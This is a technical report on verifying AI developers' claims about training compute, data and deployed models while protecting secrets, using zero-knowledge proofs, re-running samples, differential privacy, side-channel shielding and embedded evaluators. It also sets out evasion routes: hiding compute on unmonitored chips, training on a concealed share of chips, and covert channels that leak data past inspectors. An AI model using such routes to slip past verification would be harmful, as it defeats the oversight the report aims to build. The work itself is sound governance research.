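A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass or fail therefore carries at most one bit on average, and less if the inspector already expects a pass. At an expected pass rate of 99%, the average is about 0.08 bits. The example model's weights, at 16 bits each, come to about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, so copying them through verdicts would take trillions of verdicts. Other secrets are much smaller:

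| Secret | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer trained on a particular document | 1 |
| The number of layers, if there are at most 128 | 7 |
| The size of the run, as one of 1,000 values | 10 |
| The shares of ten data sources, to the nearest percentage point | 42 |
| An encryption key | 256 |
| A page of notes on a training method | 24,000 |
| The example model's weights, rounded to 4 bits each | 1.6 × 10^12 |
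| The example model's training text | 5 × 10^14 |

Limiting the number of bits the inspector receives protects the weights and the bulk of the data very well, but it does little to hide the number of layers or the data mix, which a competitor would also like to know. But if the inspector already has an encrypted copy of the weights, a 256-bit key is enough to unlock all of them. In Cankaya's design, confidential data therefore never leaves the developer's site, even in encrypted form.

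### Changing the question

An inspector that can choose a new threshold for each question learns much more than one that must use a fixed threshold. Suppose the size of a run could be any of 1,000 values, from 10^23 to 10^26 operations in steps of 10^23. The inspector asks whether the example run took fewer than 5 × 10^25 operations and gets a pass. It then tries 2.5 × 10^25 and gets a fail, so it next tries the value halfway between them. Each question looks like a reasonable claim to check, but each answer halves the range. Because 2^10 is 1,024, ten questions are enough to find the exact value.

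Rowstron describes the same problem for the language-model auditor that answers questions about secret files. An inspector could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then ask about the second, and so on. Each answer is one of four options and so reveals at most two bits, which means Rowstron's limit of 40 questions caps the leakage at 80 bits per session. But four sessions could reveal a 256-bit key. The limit should therefore apply to all questions about the same files, including those from other inspectors who might share their results.

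Fixing the questions in advance is simpler. If the threshold comes from a law or treaty and is the same for every developer, the inspector can't use it to search for a secret value. Repeating the question about the same run also gives no new information.

How much the inspector learns also depends on the form of the answer. If a failed check also identifies the false step in a run of 100,000, it reveals about 17 bits. Investigators may need some of that information, but the two sides should agree on its release beforehand.

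### Adding noise

A checking program can also add random noise to a result before releasing it or comparing it with a limit. Differential privacy is a precise guarantee for this. A program M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

At ε = 0.1, including a given record makes any output at most about 10.5% more likely, so the output is only weak evidence about whether the developer used that record.

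For a count, the program can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the count. About 95% of the time, the noise is smaller than 3Δ/ε in magnitude.

In the earlier example, a classifier flags 400 of 100,000 sampled texts. One text changes the count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the noise usually stays below 30 texts, or 0.03 percentage points. The example already allowed for a sampling error of 0.39 points, so protecting a single document reduces accuracy by almost nothing.

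The size of a run is a single number, so the developer has to decide how large a difference it wants to hide. If that difference is 10^24 operations and ε is 0.5, the noise usually stays below 6 × 10^24. The example run would still pass a limit of 10^26 almost every time. But a run of 9.9 × 10^25 would wrongly fail about 30% of the time, and a run of 1.01 × 10^26 would wrongly pass equally often. The inspector would still learn the rough size of the run if it could move the threshold.

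Each additional question weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Ten questions at 0.5 each give a total of 5, which allows some outputs to be almost 150 times as likely for one size as for another. To keep the total at 0.5, each question would need ε = 0.05, and the noise could then reach 6 × 10^25, more than the size of the example run. The number of questions therefore has to be limited even when noise is added. The noise also has to come from a random draw that neither side controls, because a developer that chose it could turn a fail into a pass.

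### Public parts of each design

Most zero-knowledge systems for AI models reveal the architecture because the equations in the proof follow the model's structure. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2025) reports that earlier proofs for image-recognition networks disclose the number and order of the layers, the size and spacing of their filters, and the shortcuts between layers. The paper's own system hides these details in a cryptographic commitment. Proving 64 runs of VGG16, an image classifier, took 30% longer than with the fastest earlier system. That increase is modest, but it was measured on a much simpler kind of network than a language model.

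Proofs of training differ in what they hide. *VeriLoRA* hides the original weights, the trained add-on, the intermediate values and the training texts. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also hides which examples the developer used at each step, and reveals only hashes, agreed budgets and whether the run followed the data policy. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a proof for a deployed model's replies that is meant to hide even whether the model is sparse. The current version still fixes the model's rough dimensions in a public profile, and Song leaves hiding across different architectures to future work.

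| Design | What the inspector sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, proof of a model's loss | Architecture, test texts, loss | Weights, intermediate values, training data, number of steps |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, proof of pre-training | Number of layers, approximate scale, number of steps, declared limits, running total of operations | Weights, data, the rest of the architecture |
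| Song, proof of replies | Size limits, token counts (including hidden reasoning), cache use | Weights, system prompts, text of the hidden reasoning |
| Secure multiparty computation | Architecture, agreed result | Weights, training data |
| Homomorphic encryption | Agreed result, running time | Weights; architecture, apart from hints in the running time |
| Cankaya, network taps and re-running | Hashes of the traffic, verdict, any labels the developer adds | The traffic itself, weights, data |

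Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that regulators already receive the number of layers and the approximate scale. A rival state may not, and it can combine the public numbers. Dividing the running total for the example run by 6 FLOP per weight per token gives the amount of training text:

3.8 × 10^25 / (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 15.6 × 10^12 tokens

The increase in the running total from one step to the next could also show when the developer changed the batch size or the length of the texts, and those changes are part of its training method. The developer could probably hide them by committing to the running total and proving only that it stays below the limit.

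Merkle trees can also reveal a dataset's size. If opening one of the example's 1.9 billion texts takes 31 hashes, the inspector knows the tree has between about 1.07 and 2.15 billion entries. The developer can hide the size by padding the tree with blank entries up to an agreed size.

An inspector can sometimes discover what a plain hash hides by hashing guesses until one matches, as with the sealed list at the start. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the inspector gets a hash of the training specification, which is safe only if the random seeds in the specification are long and unpredictable. Song adds a random number to every entry in the record of a computation, which makes the entries harder to guess.

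Sharma's protocol for finding stolen records cannot use such random numbers, so an inspector could quickly guess the public part of a language model's training data. At a gigabyte a second, a single processor would take about 17 hours to hash 60 terabytes of text, which is about the size of the example's training data. The private records would stay hidden unless the inspector already had copies.

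### The limits of "zero-knowledge"

A proof is zero-knowledge in the formal sense if a simulator, a program that knows only the public inputs, can produce fake proofs that the inspector can't tell from real ones. The inspector then learns nothing from a real proof except that the statement being proved is true, but can still use everything that follows from that statement and the public inputs.

Balan and colleagues note that a developer could answer an audit by computing any function of its data and releasing the output with a zero-knowledge proof. If the agreed function returned the first thousand words of the dataset, the inspector would learn those words even though the proof was still zero-knowledge.

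Proving a realistic statement can leak information about the training data, as the proof by Liang and colleagues shows. If the auditor chooses a single patient's record as the test text, the proved loss can serve as the score in a membership test, which estimates whether the model was trained on that record. Their security model assumes that the auditor follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages. A proof that the loss falls within an agreed range would reveal less if the test used many randomly drawn texts.

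An inspector can also learn from a missing proof, because whether an honest reply has a valid FlashProve proof depends on the model's hidden values. Song shows that any failure rate above zero can eventually reveal something about those values. If proofs failed for 1% of requests under one hidden system prompt and never under another, an inspector could distinguish the two prompts with 95% confidence after 300 requests.

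Song avoids the whole-number version and allows each operation its own small rounding error. In tests on five models, no honest result failed in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. This result is encouraging, but because one proof can check 315 samples, the tests are too few to confirm Song's target of at most about one failed proof per million replies. The target therefore relies on the argument that honest rounding always stays within the stated limits.

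The guarantee also doesn't cover the machine that makes the proof. Song requires that a proof's size, its arrival time and any failure not depend on secrets. Timing can easily break this rule, because larger models take longer to prove. In a design that hides the architecture, the developer would have to release every proof after the same delay, as with verdicts.

### Memory access, power and other traces

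Encryption does not hide which memory addresses a program uses, and on an AI chip the pattern of addresses can reveal text. *SparLeak* (2026) describes an attack on models that reduce computation by reading only selected parts of the earlier text. An attacker sharing the chip could infer properties of another user's prompt and reconstruct the words the model generated. The attack kept over 90% of its effectiveness under realistic noise and after changes to the model. One countermeasure weakened the attack but made the model's answers worse.

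Other traces reveal the model's structure. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which delays as a shared chip switched between users revealed the types and order of a network's layers. *Energon* (2025) examines what a chip's power use and temperature reveal about transformers. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used power, temperature, memory and similar readings to judge whether a machine was training or running a model, and how large the model was.

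Protected machines also leak information. *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that virtual machines with AMD's memory encryption are still vulnerable to attacks that use the processor's counts of internal events. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2018) cite work in which a compromised operating system stole entire documents from programs meant to be shielded from it.

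The evidence for large language models inside enclaves is thinner. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, finds no systematic study of leaks specific to transformers in that setting. But it notes that generating text one token at a time produces a regular series of memory accesses, which an observer may be able to follow. It seems safer to assume an enclave hides the weights much better than it hides the architecture.

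How much this matters depends on the inspector's access. The attackers in most of these experiments shared the chip or controlled the operating system. An inspector that only receives a proof or a verdict can do neither, but one that supplies and operates the machines in a guarded facility controls all the software, so the developer has to stop signals from leaving the room.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects measurements of how fast hidden signals can travel. The survey is about a developer smuggling data past an inspector's taps, but a rigged machine from the inspector could use the same routes:

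- Ordinary memory chips have transmitted 100,000 bits a second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall.
- Ultrasound has carried 180,000 bits a second over six metres of air.
- Vibrations have carried about 17 million bits a second through 6 centimetres of steel.
- Software alone has sent 1,000 bits a second along a power line by varying how much electricity a processor used.

The defences either weaken the signal or add noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest possible data rate:

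C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To keep a 1-gigahertz band below 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some existing metal enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. MIRI proposes combining cheap enclosures with jamming, sensors and inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. That estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has yet tested the full design.

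Power cables are harder to protect because filters that let the mains current through also pass some faster signals. MIRI expects that added noise could reduce the capacity for hidden signals to tens of bits a second per cable. At 30 bits a second, leaking the example model's weights would take almost 7,000 years, but leaking a page of notes would take 13 minutes.

The legitimate connection to the inspector needs protection too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that removes signals hidden in timing, in the physical properties of the transmission and in network headers. The paper notes that later checks of hashed data can't deal with these signals. Sensors can also leak information, since power readings taken to catch smuggling could reveal the size of a model. In Cankaya's design, the inspector's radio and sound sensors therefore send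 only an alarm.

### Equipment and people

Secrets remain on site after the inspector reaches a verdict. Overwriting a machine's memory with random data erases only the memory that both sides know about. MIRI warns that undeclared drives inside servers could survive a scheduled wipe, and recommends opening randomly chosen servers to look for them. Cankaya's list of open problems includes flash storage that cannot be fully erased. It seems safest to leave any machine that has held weights with the developer or destroy it in front of both sides.

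Rules for staff can limit how much information a person carries out. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* discusses secure rooms (SCIFs) and, as a softer measure, laptops with no USB ports, printer or video output. An auditor using such a laptop can take out only what they can read from the screen and copy by hand. The company can also watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely. At 40 words a minute, a person could copy about 770,000 bits in an eight-hour day. Copying the example model's weights at that rate would take more than 20,000 years, but copying a page of notes would take about 15 minutes. An experienced engineer may need to remember only one sentence to take out something useful.

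Secrets are safest when no person sees them, which is partly why Cankaya wants to automate as much of the inspection as possible. People still have to install equipment, examine cables and guard the building. Cankaya suggests recording who enters and which devices they touch, and having inspectors from different backgrounds watch one another. Barring inspectors from later working for a competitor could deter a commercial auditor's staff, but not a rival government's inspectors, because they already work for the other side.

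## Choosing methods for a given inspection and handling a failed check

A national regulator can use much weaker tools than a rival state would need. The table compares the technical methods with two simpler ones: letting outside evaluators work at the developer, and auditing the developer's reports of its chip use.

| Method | Extra cost | Whom the two sides must trust | Largest demonstration | Claims it serves | Readiness |
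|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested chips | 11–24% more time per training step | Chip maker; anyone with access to the machine | Training 43 billion weights on 8 chips | Identity, data; size on attested chips only | On sale, but weak against the machine's owner |
| Re-running samples | 2–8% for exact results, plus 1–3% of the original cluster per copy | Their own machines and guards | Exact fine-tuning re-runs at 14 billion weights | All three | Parts in pilots |
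| Zero-knowledge proof of training | About 1,000 times the work per proved step; 2–10% overall with sampling (estimate) | Cryptography; network taps | Fine-tuning add-ons for 13 billion weights | All three | Proof of concept around 2029 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of replies | 70–95 times the work per proved reply | Cryptography | Sparse model with 400 billion weights | Identity | Prototype with tight limits |
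| MPC or HE | 1,000 times the work or more | That the parties follow the protocol | Running 8 billion weights | Data; secret tests | Research |
| Statistical tests of the training record | 1.3% of training to test 1% of the documents | Whoever runs the tests | 1 billion weights | Data | Research |
| Outside evaluators on site | A few salaries | The evaluators; what the developer shows them | Work inside leading developers | All three, by judgement | In use |
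| Audited compute reports | Logging and auditors | The auditors | None | Size | Proposal |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The one for attested chips comes from a single server, for example, and the 2–10% is for a system that nobody has built. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors can verify the amount of computation and the origin of training data now or soon. That seems right for a cooperative developer, but optimistic for a rival state.

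### A regulator and a domestic developer

Suppose the developer of the 405-billion-weight model tells its own government that the run took fewer than 10^26 operations. For this to be false, it must have hidden at least 6.2 × 10^25 operations, more than the declared run itself. The regulator can look for fraud on that scale with a fairly small sample:

1. The developer commits to its data, settings and starting weights, then publishes a hash of a checkpoint about every two hours, or 1,000 in all.
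2. After training, the regulator picks 40 intervals between checkpoints. Thirty are random, and the others are the first interval and the nine with the largest weight changes. Its staff watch the developer re-run them on randomly chosen chips in the developer's own data centre, and accept small differences.
3. The developer accounts for all its chips, and the regulator compares this with purchase, power and cloud records. The hidden work would have taken about 43 million H100-hours at Meta's speed.
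4. Once the model is in use, a protected server re-runs 1,600 random replies a day, which takes about an hour and a half of H100 time.

Checking the 30 random intervals has a 96% chance of exposing a developer that falsified a tenth of the record. The other ten are meant to catch a single jump to the weights of a larger model. Accepting small differences leaves room for gradual tampering, but the regulator can also question engineers under oath and protect whistleblowers. I would require exact arithmetic only from developers that already use it.

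### Two rival states

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the hardest case, which involves two states with the world's most advanced hacking abilities. Evasion must be either very likely to fail or too small to matter, and the inspection equipment must not make the data centre less secure.

Neither side should then rely on attestation. The most promising design is Cankaya's, with the network taps and three small clusters described earlier. The developer trains with exact arithmetic and commits to 30,000 checkpoints. Each week the two sides jointly pick some intervals at random, 300 in total, and the developer deletes the checkpoints it no longer needs. The same clusters later re-run replies from the model in use.

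The inspector's chips must reproduce the developer's results bit for bit. Gensyn has shown that different types of chip can produce identical results, but only for a small model. Until someone shows this at full scale, the inspector would have to buy the developer's type of chip on the open market and take the precautions against backdoors described earlier.

The costs below assume $3 per H100-hour (about $93 million for the whole run), $20 per terabyte of storage per month, and $250,000 per employee per year. The regulator needs three people for three months, and the two states need 40 people for six months.

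| Item | Regulator | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic during training | none | $7.6 million |
| Hashing | negligible | up to $1.4 million |
| Checkpoint storage | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Re-running training samples | $3.7 million | $2.8 million |
| Blocking hidden signals | none | up to $0.9 million |
| Staff | $0.2 million | $5 million |
| Total | $4.1 million (4% of the run) | about $18 million (20%) |

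The total for rival states excludes the taps, any slowdown from making different chips produce matching results, and the search for hidden data centres. Cankaya expects that checking only aggregates, such as a model's total training computation, will not be enough, so the design keeps evidence about individual workloads.

For the search, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If two layers each miss a violation 30% of the time and fail independently, both miss it 9% of the time. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

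### Letting people in

Most of this equipment would be unnecessary if the developer let people it trusted read its files. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings. But Anthropic can require redactions, and it supplies the team's equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

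METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could say so. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data, including data on training compute. METR took no payment, but at the salaries assumed above, the work would cost about $130,000, a small fraction of the cost of either technical design.

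OpenAI's terms are narrower. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.
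- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using its checkpoints and monitoring records.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves its staff and that it cannot publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted report.
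- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Critics told NPR that the assessors have narrow assignments and no access to OpenAI's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

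None of these assignments involves verifying the size of a run from a committed record, but they let people investigate questions too vague for a program to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk of "verifying" is premature, because companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. A regulator could use both approaches, with on-site evaluators deciding which records deserve a technical check.

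This arrangement is less useful to a rival state, because it would not trust the other side's evaluators, and the developer would not give the rival's evaluators the access an employee has. Evaluators are also targets for spies. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

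### Audited reports of compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by having developers regularly report what their chips are doing and having outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips needs these reports, because a developer can break such a rule on chips that nobody monitors.

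*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure for reporting compute use. The developer logs every job with its owner, chip type, chip-hours, and code or model. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, separates work that makes models more capable from other work, and estimates idle time. About every two weeks, it publishes the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other" category. Dean and Larsen want the reports to go through a channel that punishes false statements, such as financial disclosures.

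They estimate that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if developers try to cheat. If that means 6% of all computation, a developer with 100,000 H100s could hide 6,000 of them. At Meta's speed, those 6,000 could perform 7.6 × 10^25 operations in a year, twice the example run. The reports could show broadly how a company divides its computing between research and customers, but they could not rule out a second model of this size.

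### Whether to check inference or training first

Some researchers would start by verifying that chips run only approved models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes proving which model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. It treats evidence about training as a topic for future research. Developers have their own reason to want proof of which model is running, because it also reveals tampering by insiders. During a pause on training, these checks could let data centres keep serving customers.

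Relying on training limits is also a problem because, as *The Inference Gap* points out, the same weights can give much better results when a model uses more computation to answer. A developer could keep a training run below the legal threshold and use this extra computation afterwards to make up for the lost performance.

However, checks on inference may not stop training. Many proposals restrict communication between servers, because ordinary training exchanges far more data than serving customers does. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second per server, sending one full update for the example model would take about 22 hours. But reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, which is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer could generate answers on the 95% of its chips under inspection and train on those answers with a hidden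 5%. The split is plausible, since writing 30 answers and training on the best one makes generation about 90% of the work. The hidden 5% is also less than the error that Dean and Larsen expect in audited reports.

A strict list of approved weights would weaken this attack. The inspected chips could not load the newly trained weights, so they would keep producing answers from the old model, which should become less useful as training continues. The developer could get around this if it could have new versions approved every few days. The attack's success therefore depends largely on how often the weights may change and on whether inspectors can find the hidden chips.

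It makes sense to deploy inference checks first because they are closer to ready. But developers should start committing to their training records now, because they can't do so after a run has finished. Inspectors can develop better ways to check those records later.

### When a check fails

A mismatch can have an innocent cause. If one in 1,000 checks of honest training fails, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks is 26%, by the sampling formula given earlier. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 30,000 checks.

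Hardware faults alone are far more common than that. In the design for rival states, each interval takes about 1,028 chip-hours to train and the same again to re-run. At the rates cited earlier of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, between 2% and 19% of intervals would contain an error in the original or the re-run. If every error changed the result, an honest developer would fail about 6 to 56 of 300 checks. A developer that falsified 1% of its intervals would add only about three failures, so counting mismatches is not enough to tell the two developers apart.

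The two sides therefore have to find the cause of each one:

- Repeating the interval on other machines exposes an error in the re-run. If the new results agree with each other but not with the record, the problem is in the original.
- A software update can change the order of additions, so every interval after a certain date fails. Re-running with the old version, whose hash should be in the record, fixes this.
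- If the developer has lost a checkpoint, it can restart from an earlier one and recreate it. With exact arithmetic, the published hash proves that the copy is right. If it cannot recreate the file, it fails the check.

Suppose that one honest check in 1,000 still fails for no known reason:

| Unexplained mismatches in 300 checks | Honest developer | Developer that falsified 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 26% | 96% |
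| At least 2 | 4% | 84% |
| At least 3 | 0.4% | 64% |

A sensible rule might be to draw another 300 intervals after two or more unexplained mismatches. An honest developer would have at least two in each draw only about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 71% for the cheating developer.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If the two sides keep getting different results, they can use refereed delegation, in which a referee repeats only the operation on which they disagree. Gensyn's Verde, a 2025 system, applies this to machine learning:

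1. Both sides start from the same checkpoint and hash their state after each step. They compare the hashes halfway through. If these match, the disagreement began later, and if not, earlier. Even for a run of 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons find the first step that differs.
2. They search the operations within that step in the same way. If there are 16,000, this takes 14 comparisons and leads to one operation with the same inputs but different outputs.
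3. The referee performs that operation and sees whose output is right.

This finds the correct result as long as one side is honest, and it exposes a false accusation by the inspector as easily as cheating by the developer. It requires exact arithmetic, because otherwise results from honest parties would differ almost immediately.

Rival states could narrow the dispute further, to a single number in the output. In the example model, that number is typically a sum of 16,384 products, which a very simple processor can calculate. The two sides would then need to trust only that processor, not an AI chip. The calculation's inputs contain about 64 kilobytes of the developer's secrets, so it should stay inside the guarded facility. Alternatively, the developer could prove the result in zero knowledge with about 1.5 million equations, a tiny fraction of what a whole training step would need.

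The referee can show that a recorded number is wrong, but not why. A random fault usually spoils one calculation, and the training then continues correctly from the faulty value. A falsified record is more likely to contain many wrong numbers, or one change that moves the weights towards a different model. Hardware logs and a test of the chip that produced the number can help distinguish a fault from falsification.

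If the cause is still unclear, the inspector needs more access. It could check every interval around the mismatch, then examine the code and logs inside the facility, then interview the engineers. A regulator can order these steps, but rival states have to write them into the agreement, with deadlines and limits on what each step may reveal. They also have to decide what happens if the developer refuses. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal a violation in itself, and that inspectors could presume the developer is hiding a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.
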